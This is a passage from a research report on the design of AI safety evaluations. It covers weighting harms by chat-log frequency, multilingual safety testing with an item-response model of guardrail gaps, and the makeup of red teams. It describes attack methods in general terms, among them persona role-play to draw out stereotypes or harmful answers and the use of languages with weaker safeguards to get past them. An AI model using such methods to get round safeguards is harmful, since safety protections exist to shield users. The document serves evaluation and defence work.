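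### Logs of real conversations

Logs contain requests that an evaluation maker would be unlikely to invent. In one conversation from WildChat, the source of Yu and colleagues' category weights, a user asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed and then asked for code to split a bill. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. The publication requirement probably kept out many of the most sensitive conversations.

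Finding the harmful requests in a log this large requires a classifier, and different classifiers flag different messages. Of the two that Zhao and colleagues tried, one flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic and the other, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers checked cases that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. An evaluation maker who searched with OpenAI's tool alone would miss 42% of the messages that at least one tool flagged.

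### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Logs can also supply weights for the harm categories. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of WildChat traffic. The table shows all four categories in their Claude 3 Haiku example. The failure rates come from AIR-Bench 2024 and are the share of prompts the model didn't refuse. The traffic shares appear to be per turn, meaning one message and its answer.

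| Category | Failure rate in the test | Share of WildChat turns | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix, because its main table swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content. The main table's rates give about 9 failures per 1,000 turns for sexual content and 1.5 for violence, but the correct figures are 11.5 and 1.2. Sexual content is the weaker category both before and after weighting.

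The model's failure rate across the four categories is 10.4% when they are weighted equally. It rises to 18.5% when they are weighted by their shares in WildChat, because sexual content makes up 86% of the traffic in these categories.

The weights can also reverse a comparison between two models. The appendix gives refusal rates for 20 models, including Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. With equal weights, Opus fails 14.9% of the time and Llama 17.1%, but with WildChat's weights, Opus fails 28.9% of the time and Llama 19.8%. Opus does better in three of the categories but refuses only 68.8% of the sexual requests, against 80.2% for Llama. Yu and colleagues' claim that their method preserves model rankings is true only within a single category.

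Frequency also doesn't measure severity. By this calculation, sexual content produces about 1,000 times as many failures as self-harm. But an erotic story may harm nobody if an adult asked for it, while a single answer about suicide methods can contribute to a death. Anyone who considers the average self-harm failure more than 1,000 times worse would still put self-harm first.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose multiplying by severity as well. In their copyright example, they measure severity by the damages American courts award. Awards within two standard deviations of the typical one (on a logarithmic scale) range from about $345 to $2.9 million. With a range that wide, the assumed severity can easily matter more than the difference between two models' refusal rates.

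### Whose conversations supply the weights

WildChat's users are an unusual group. Zhao and colleagues hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and links to it circulated on Reddit, so they expect people in IT and members of particular forums to be overrepresented. They also suspect that the lack of registration attracted people with requests they would avoid making under their own names. About 47% of users' internet addresses were in the United States, Russia or China. A few heavy users can also have a visible effect. For example, 211 people used one prompt for erotic stories 3,903 times.

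Other collections would give different weights. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, but about 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, two other collections of chatbot conversations. In Open Assistant, a set of conversations with crowdsourced prompts, violence was more common than sexual content. Weights from Open Assistant would bring Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate back to about 10%, although they rest on only a few dozen flagged messages per category. Toxicity also varies between products. In *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbots, the average toxicity score was 0.0407 for conversations with Claude and 0.0088 for those with Perplexity. A developer who uses weights from another company's users may be off by a factor of four or more.

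Where people live also affects what they use chatbots for. Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries for *Building LLMs?*, about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use them for more ambitious tasks, sometimes as substitutes for scarce lawyers, teachers and journalists. Those in Europe, North America and Oceania were generally more cautious. In the United Arab Emirates, an AI tutor translates lessons between English and Arabic for students who struggle with the language of instruction. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part, a chatbot gives people legal information for their cases.

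A wrong answer is more dangerous for a claimant who has no lawyer to catch it. AILuminate's rule for specialized advice would pass that answer if it included a disclaimer. Weighting prompts by WildChat usage would do little to correct this, since 62% of a sample of its English conversations began with a request for writing help.

Popken and Raman can't estimate how common any of these uses is from 56 interviews in three fields. Their examples are more useful as a list of situations that prompts should cover. None of the companies they spoke with reported evaluating harms in many countries at once.

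## Which languages are tested and how

Most open prompt sets are in English, so evaluation makers usually start with English prompts when testing a model in another language. They can translate these with software, have speakers of the language correct the software's translations, or ask speakers to write new prompts about harms where they live, and each method finds different failures.

### Translation and local authorship

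Machine translation is an inexpensive way to test whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Swahili. But if nobody checks the translation, the model may be answering a different request.

Speakers can catch most of these errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, used translation software that often confused it with Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct much of the output.

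Even a perfectly translated prompt can produce a false failure if its premise doesn't hold where the user lives. The Canadian team judged answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping with the request would not have infringed Canadian copyright, but a model that did so could still have been marked as failing.

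Translating English prompts also can't add a harm that their writers never thought of. MLCommons gives the example of a user asking whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement gift. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral, so a good answer would mention this. An English-speaking prompt writer has no reason to ask about clocks, so there would be no prompt to translate.

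Prompts written by local speakers can cover such cases, but they make languages harder to compare. If the Korean and Bengali prompts are about different things, a higher failure rate in Korean may only mean that the Korean prompts were harder. Translation keeps the request roughly constant, which is a good reason to keep using it for comparisons.

### The exercises led by Singapore

The joint test covered ten languages and two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's rules), and people reviewed the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

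The averages hide larger differences. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model answered acceptably only about half the time. Japanese and Korean have far more training data than Kiswahili, so plentiful data didn't guarantee good protection. English did worse on privacy than some other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

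These results come from one run per language and, in most languages, only a few reviewers. The institutes calculated the reported rates from human verdicts because the judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

A model's poor language skills can also be mistaken for safety. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model replied in a mixture of Telugu and English, and included where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The reply reveals nothing about the man, but it isn't good evidence of a working privacy safeguard. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for some of these cases.

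In an earlier exercise run by Singapore in November and December 2024, more than 350 participants from nine countries tried to elicit stereotypes from four models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that they elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes in the regional languages. That total isn't a failure rate, so it can't show which language is safest. The results are more useful as local examples that a later evaluation could turn into fixed prompts.

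### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A high violation rate in Swahili can combine the effects of several causes. The model may be unsafe in every language, the prompts may be unusually hard, the model may handle Swahili badly, or a few prompts may be especially likely to elicit violations in Swahili.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated them with item response theory. Psychologists use this family of statistical models to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each exam question at the same time. Here the "student" is an AI model and a "correct" answer is a safe one. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is:

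$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\left(\alpha_i\left[\theta_j + \delta_{jL} - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for that model's strength or weakness in one language. The three terms in the inner brackets make a safe answer less likely:

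- $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to all prompts.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.

Finally, $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and a model's general safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 2, the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. If $\tau$ alone changes, a typical gap of 0.46 lowers this to 82%, and a gap of 5 lowers it to 5%.

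The data alone don't show whether a language is hard overall or many individual prompts happen to be hard in it. The researchers therefore selected 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages, held their $\tau$ close to zero and used them as a common scale. They acknowledge that these anchor prompts are only relatively stable, so the split between $\gamma$ and $\tau$ is less certain than the raw failure rates.

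The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests with translations into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. The team ran every prompt ten times in all ten languages on 61 model configurations, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The configurations came from only 16 models by five developers, most of them run at four randomness settings, so the sample is closer to 16 than to 61 for claims about models in general. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 300.

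### When English is the weakest language

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in any of the other nine languages, although researchers usually expect safeguards to be weaker in low-resource languages, those with little training data. The share was about the same, 6 of 16, with only one configuration per model.

The reversal was large in xAI's Grok models. Those running without a reasoning step gave harmful answers to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

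Obvious failures to understand the prompts do not explain Grok's results in Bengali. The researchers had another language model look for answers that showed such confusion, and removing them changed Grok's failure rates by less than one percentage point in each of the four languages they checked. Grok may still have lacked the Bengali to give useful harmful answers, even where it understood the requests.

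The reversal may also occur because prompts written in English make better attacks in English. It appeared in a second dataset, XSafety, but people wrote those prompts in English first too, so the replication doesn't rule this out. The differences between developers are better evidence, because all the models received the same prompts and most didn't show the reversal. Something about how developers train their models probably matters, though the study doesn't identify what.

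Models can also be safer in a language than in English on average and still do worse on many prompts. With the anchors excluded, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. The common worry about low-resource languages is therefore partly right, but it is a poor guide to which language will have the highest overall failure rate.

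### How much of the gap is bad translation?

Native speakers rated 945 of the translated Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. They found noticeable problems in 106 (11%), including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. This is a high error rate for a dataset its makers described as natively translated.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but a few bad translations had a large effect. One English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car, but the Bengali version asks how to warm one up. Of the nine combinations of prompt and language with a $\tau$ above 5, seven were this prompt in different languages.

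This weakens Zhang, Patel and colleagues' finding that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms, with theft at the top. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft average 4.02, but the eleven that don't involve hot-wiring average about 2.1, slightly below bullying and discrimination. Weapons still rank fairly high, but theft ranks first mostly because of one prompt.

Good translations can also fail. The speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Bengali prompt, for example, asked for a person's American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. With just 30 cases reviewed, such mismatches are only a plausible explanation for some of the gaps.

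The researchers also hid one language at a time and predicted its results from the other nine. Given one safe and one harmful answer, their model gave the safe one the higher probability of being safe 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding $\tau$ did not change this figure. A developer can therefore learn something about an untested language from tested ones, but has to test in the language itself to find which prompts fail there.

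### What MLCommons built and released

The first version of AILuminate was English-only. MLCommons has since added French and limited Chinese text evaluations and begun research on Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and other languages. In March 2026 it announced a culturally specific benchmark with more than 7,000 prompts from four places. It planned to release part of the dataset and a paper in June, followed by an initial benchmark for researchers in the summer.

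*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) describes 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, in eight languages, including English but not Japanese. It gives the methods and first results, but refers to the dataset's release as a future step.

Regional teams identified the risks, but they mostly wrote the prompts in English from a template. A typical prompt combines "Should I gift this?" with a photo of a clock. Speakers of each language then translated the text. The template makes the regions easier to compare, but Parrish and colleagues warn that it may underestimate failures on more natural requests, such as ones that mix languages. The Korean team also rewrote 150 prompts with local vocabulary and realistic social situations.

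Graders judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Encouraging someone to give a clock as a gift counts as safe but inappropriate, while encouraging someone to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore, where importing one is illegal, counts as unsafe. The table shows some of the safety scores for the three anonymous models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is safer.

| Place and language | Model A | Model B | Model C |
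|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, English | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| India, English | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| India, Hindi | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Singapore, English | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Singapore, Tamil | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Taiwan, English | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Taiwan, Chinese | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Model C did much worse in Bengali, Hindi and Tamil than in English. Model A did worse in Bengali but better in Hindi, Tamil and Chinese, so the direction of the gap again depends on the model. Several scores match fractions such as 1/21 and 1/22, which suggests that some rest on only about 20 answers, so small differences mean little. For the models with few violations, the automated judge also missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people found.

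Having local people write the prompts still leaves gaps in coverage. Singapore supplied 1,000 of the 2,377 distinct prompt ideas and India only 244, though the overall scores are weighted so that large sets don't dominate. The clock example comes from the Singapore data, but the human graders for Singapore were Malay and Tamil speakers. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that this left out Chinese Singaporeans, the people most likely to recognize the problem with the clock.

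### Coverage and commitments

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. In its July 2026 brief, the Forum suggests testing in tiers, with full tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for others and a minimum standard for low-resource languages. The number of speakers is one of its criteria for choosing the high-priority languages.

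The Forum recommends testing for jailbreaks in a wider range of languages, because attackers can exploit a language that few customers use. An attacker with translation software can look for the language with the weakest safeguards, while someone who speaks only Javanese depends on the safeguards in Javanese. Prioritizing languages by number of speakers is therefore sensible when testing protections for ordinary users, but works badly when testing defenses against attackers.

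The Forum also recommends prompts written by native speakers and separate results for each language. Both are good practices, but the brief doesn't say which of the Forum's member companies follow them.

On February 19, 2026, at a summit in India, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two voluntary pledges is to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. Lokmat Times reported that this pledge preserves "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

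That flexibility means a company could probably meet the pledge by translating an English test. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments but worry that companies could treat them as a formality. They point out that an English health test translated into an Indian language may omit questions Indian users have about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries.

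In the other pledge, the companies agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The findings are due by the next summit. If they include languages and subjects, evaluators could weight their prompts using data from a much broader group of people than WildChat's users.

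## Who the red-teamers are

A red team is a group of people or programs that try to make a model give harmful answers. Unlike a fixed prompt set, a red team can change its approach after each reply. Because the attackers keep deciding what to try next, their knowledge and habits matter even more than a prompt writer's. Developers have found human attackers mainly by hiring crowdworkers, inviting experts, holding public contests, and recruiting members of the groups a model may harm.

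### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

One of the earliest and best-documented pools of attackers is the 324 crowdworkers in the United States whom Anthropic paid to attack its early models between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described the project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released the 38,961 attacks.

Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance work. Those on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and those on Upwork earned $20 an hour. At each turn of a conversation, a worker saw two answers from the model and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

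The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They told workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", gave them a few example topics and let them decide the rest. Anthropic then trained a scoring model on the workers' choices between answers and used it to make other models safer. The workers' ideas of harm therefore influenced the safeguards as well as the attacks.

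Only 115 of the 324 workers (35%) answered a demographic survey. None was aged 18 to 24, and two were 65 or older. There were 94 white respondents, 10 Black, 3 Asian and 1 Hispanic. With the remaining categories, the counts add up to 115, so each person apparently gave one answer, and some Hispanic respondents may have chosen another category. Ganguli and colleagues write that 66% had at least a college degree, twice the national figure of 32.9%, though their table shows 74 of 115, or 64%.

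The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether people of different ages or backgrounds attacked differently. In a random sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behavior such as lying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff found that they could get harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character. The released data doesn't include this type of attack.

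Pay probably affected the mix of prompts too. Some workers asked for an insulting term for one group after another, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. This lets workers who are paid per conversation finish each one quickly, but it fills the data with near-identical prompts.

### How many people's ideas are in the data

About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people. A standard way to express this kind of concentration is the effective number of contributors, the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration. If $p_i$ is person $i$'s share of all the attacks, it is:

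$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The result would be 324 if all 324 workers had made the same number of attacks, and 1 if one person had made all of them.

The published summary gives only the split between the 50 busiest workers and everyone else, but that is enough for an upper limit. The sum of squares is smallest when people within each group contribute equally. In that case, each of the 50 has a share of 0.8/50 and each of the other 274 has a share of 0.2/274:

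$$\sum_i p_i^2 \geq \frac{0.8^2}{50} + \frac{0.2^2}{274} \approx 0.0128 + 0.0001 = 0.0129$$

One divided by this sum is about 77, so the pool of 324 was equivalent to at most about 77 equal contributors, and fewer if some of the 50 made many more attacks than others. For example, if one person had made 10% of all the attacks, the limit would fall to about 50. The released data include an anonymous ID for each worker, so anyone can calculate the exact figure.

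Ganguli and colleagues repeated their main analysis with adjustments for the busiest workers and for differences in skill, and their conclusions about which models were harder to attack didn't change. This is good evidence that the concentration of attacks among a few workers didn't distort the comparison between models. But the adjustments don't add the ideas of people who made few attacks or none. We also can't use the survey to describe the 50 workers who matter most, because nobody knows how many of them answered it, and in principle all 115 respondents could have come from the other 274.

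### Invited experts

Most crowdworkers can't tell whether a model's instructions for a bomb would work, so developers also invite specialists. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk, law and healthcare. In the model's system card, a safety report published in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that these experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had favored people with advanced education or industry experience. It also wrote that its choice of experts had probably influenced how they interpreted risks, and given more weight to the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

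This is an unusually direct statement of a red team's reference population, though it gives no counts by country or language. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives less information about its crowd workers than the company's 2022 paper, because it omits their backgrounds.

"Expert" can also mean several things. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Their interviewees distinguished knowledge of how AI systems work, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and knowledge of what a particular community finds harmful. One interviewee, a physician, complained that tests based on medical exam questions don't reflect the practice of medicine. Another objected that companies were recruiting people with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust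 their results. Both complaints are reasonable, but they support recruiting different people, since a doctor may miss a software exploit that a security tester would find in minutes, and the tester may not recognize a dangerous dose.

Contracts can also keep an expert's knowledge out of an evaluation. Developers usually require outside red-teamers to sign confidentiality agreements. Singh and colleagues report that some red-teamers chose not to raise a safety problem with the company that hired them, because doing so might have stopped them from discussing it publicly later.

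### Public contests

Contests open red-teaming to people a company might never think to invite. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, members of the public spent three days attacking eight models from leading developers. One participant, a community college student, asked a model about her home town in India, which she said was too small to find even on Google. The model gave a general reply with no specifics about the town. At another public event, a participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighborhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and the model couldn't answer.

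These failures are mild compared with giving instructions for a weapon, but an outsider would have had trouble finding them, or even recognizing a wrong answer about Oscarville. Singh and colleagues also cite Anthropic's view that public exercises tend to find general types of harm and seldom explore high-risk areas in depth. That seems plausible for an event where people have limited time and no specialist preparation.

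Contests also leave out people who don't hear about the event, aren't free to attend or don't feel welcome. Organizers can correct some of this, and one organizer the researchers interviewed made a point of bringing in community college students. Most of these events happen after a model's release, when participants can point out problems but have little say in how developers build the system.

### Three red teams compared with users' complaints

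A 2024 project at Google offers a rare chance to compare what different red teams attacked. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people attack one of the company's models in January 2024. They didn't want to leave the subjects to chance, so software generated separate instructions for each conversation. These set up to five things:

- the safety rule to break
- how aggressively to try
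- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information
- a topic, which attackers could choose freely but had to commit to before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the gender, race or combination of the two to target

The pool was more varied than Anthropic's in some respects. Of the 313 people who attacked or graded, about 24% were Black, 13% Hispanic and 14% aged 18 to 24. Still, all lived in the United States and worked only in English, and just 1% were 65 or older. The researchers paid participants for their time, so participants had no reason to rush.

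Red-teamers who were assigned targets found that the model reproduced stereotypes more often about women of color than about white men. Race and gender considered separately didn't fully explain the pattern. The red-teamers might have missed it if they had chosen their own targets.

Weidinger and colleagues then compared their conversations with Anthropic's 2022 attacks, the DEF CON attacks, and conversations from 2023 that users of a commercial system had flagged because the model did something undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, converted the text into numbers that represent its meaning, and used software to sort the conversations into 20 clusters. Reviewers labeled each cluster. The table shows the share of each source's conversations in each of seven clusters.

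| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
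| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Total variation distance sums up such differences in one number. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of two collections that fall in cluster $c$, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they share no clusters. A distance of 0.3 means that 30% of one collection would have to move to other clusters for the mixes to match.

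Across all 20 clusters, the distance from the flagged conversations is about 0.70 for Anthropic's attacks, 0.69 for STAR's and 0.55 for DEF CON's. Much of this distance comes from ordinary requests. Advice and recommendations were the subject of nearly a third of the flagged conversations, but of at most 1.3% of any red team's attacks.

The red teams also differed from one another. The distance is 0.59 between Anthropic and STAR, 0.63 between Anthropic and DEF CON, and 0.66 between DEF CON and STAR. Their attacks had little more in common with each other than with users' complaints. STAR's attacks concentrated on race and gender because of its instructions. The other two projects gave attackers more freedom, but their attacks still clustered in areas the organizers hadn't singled out.

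The distances are only rough measures of a coverage gap. Users flag answers for many reasons, including refusals and poor quality, so the flagged conversations aren't a sample of harmful ones. STAR's attackers also couldn't upload documents, while users of real products often can. Excluding the clusters for image tasks, software tasks and conversations in which the model was unable to respond lowers the distances to 0.66, 0.48 and 0.65, which are still large. DEF CON's closer match is also partly due to the number of refusals in its data, which depends on the models as well as the attackers.

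Weidinger and colleagues add that differences in writing style between models, or between red-teamers and ordinary users, may have affected the clusters. They also note that they compared existing collections and didn't run a controlled experiment. They still conclude that none of the red teams fully overlaps with the flagged conversations, and that covering real failures needs more work.

### Attackers from the groups under attack

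STAR found no good evidence that members of a demographic group are better than other people at getting a model to insult that group, even though they may have heard such insults all their lives. It assigned half of the attacks on each group to members and half to non-members. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for non-members. When breaking any rule counted, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for non-members. Neither difference was statistically significant, but membership did affect how people graded the answers.

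A success rate measures only part of what members contribute, though, because a familiar slur and a stereotype that no outsider knows each count as one success. STAR's instructions also specified the group and the rule in advance, so a member's own knowledge probably mattered less.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard them as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities, and this prejudice can affect hiring, dating and marriage. Outsiders can easily overlook the harm because the prejudice looks like a judgment of merit. It would also be missing from a list that covers only race, gender and religion.

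The participants had 20 minutes of training and then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce these stereotypes. Most chose ChatGPT. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The researchers supplied general templates, such as giving the model a prejudiced character to play, and the participants filled them with situations from their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighborhood rejected tutors from regional universities, and had the model play a parent who interviews such a tutor and then ridicules the tutor to a friend.

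Participants also noticed harms that a list of banned words would miss. They consistently judged it harmful when an answer treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it through personal effort.

Participants' distress and negative emotions rose during the session by about one standard deviation of the change in scores. They became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, though their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. One said a discriminatory answer felt "like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and many described pride in protecting others like themselves.

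Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of graduates from prestigious universities, so their study shows how people used their experience, but not whether outsiders would have found fewer or different failures. Without one, it is also hard to separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading offensive text for 45 minutes. As a safeguard, they turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. This was clearly the right decision, but it may have narrowed the study's coverage by excluding some of the people whom discrimination had hurt most.

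The two studies support recruiting members of affected groups more for the situations they can suggest than for a higher success rate. An evaluation maker could collect these situations through interviews and have other people carry out the attacks. This might spare members some of the distress, though neither study tested the approach.

### What employers let a red team look for

A red team's members and their managers both influence what it searches for. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work at technology companies, universities and government projects. The interviewees' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year of experience.

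Few of the interviewees used research on actual users. Their answers about whom they were trying to protect were vague and inconsistent. One said people who easily believe others, another said teenagers, and a third said only the customers of the company's shopping platform. A red team that hasn't decided whom it is protecting will probably test for whatever its members or managers worry about.

Some red-teamers worked from lists that other people had written. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online opinion. The expert's task was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of the terms. Hiring a more varied group for this job would change little, because the agencies and firms had already decided what counted as a failure.

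Managers could also stop red-teamers whose attacks were succeeding. Companies often brought in red-teamers just before a product's release, when fixing a serious flaw would be expensive. One tester's boss hinted that the "blue team", the engineers defending the system, should win. When another tester's team paused the sensors behind a weather prediction system, the team's leaders ordered it to stop the attacks.

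Junior staff are badly placed to resist such pressure. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues recruited interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, so their study can't show how common these practices are in China or elsewhere. But it is a good reason to ask who could overrule a red team as well as who was on it.

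### The worst-case objection

One can argue that a red team doesn't need to represent anyone, because its job is to find failures. A bank testing its vault hires the best safecrackers it can find, not a cross-section of its customers. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, whoever finds it, and the developer can then fix it for everyone. A random sample of chatbot users would probably be quite bad at finding jailbreaks.

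The argument is correct about what a successful attack proves. It's much weaker when the red team finds nothing, because a search reaches only what the searchers think of. Suppose that a certain failure appears only when someone asks about a custom that one community knows, and that each attacker from that community has a 30% chance of asking. With $m$ such attackers on the team, the chance that at least one of them finds the failure is:

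$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^m$$

The chance that the red team finds the problem is 30% with one attacker who knows the custom and 97% with ten. With none, it is zero, even if the team adds a thousand other skilled attackers.

So a red team needs enough people with relevant knowledge from each part of the target population where an undiscovered failure would matter, but it doesn't have to match the population's proportions. If the community makes up 1% of users, including ten of its members in a team of 100 gives it ten times its share, which is a sensible choice for this failure. For jailbreaks that work on any subject, technical skill may matter far more than background.

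Red-teamers choose requests that they hope will make the model fail. This matters once someone saves the attacks and uses them as a fixed test, because the share that succeeds then looks like a violation rate. Workers in Anthropic's 2022 project rated about 35% of their attacks successful, which doesn't mean that ordinary users received harmful answers 35% of the time. Singh and colleagues warn against assuming that red-team data show failure rates in normal use.

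A saved set of attacks also reflects the habits of the people who wrote it. A random sample of 1,000 attacks from the 2022 data would contain about 800 by the same 50 or so people, and an average over those prompts would not show this. Other evaluators have since tested dozens of newer models on attacks written against older chatbots. This can show whether old weaknesses remain, but nobody has adapted those attacks to the newer models' answers, so a low failure rate is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do now.

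One practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed said that nobody uses a red team to prove that a system is safe, and that a separate measurement phase does this. But the practitioner added that measurement often starts from the red team's findings, when someone reports a strange answer and colleagues look for more like it. If nobody on the red team thinks to ask about a subject, the measurement phase may never cover it either.

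## Who the human graders are

Evaluation makers who use human graders usually ask three to five people about each answer and merge their verdicts into one. Outsiders can rarely check who these people are. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 candidate records and found eight safety datasets that report both the demographics and the countries of their graders.

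### One answer and its 104 graders

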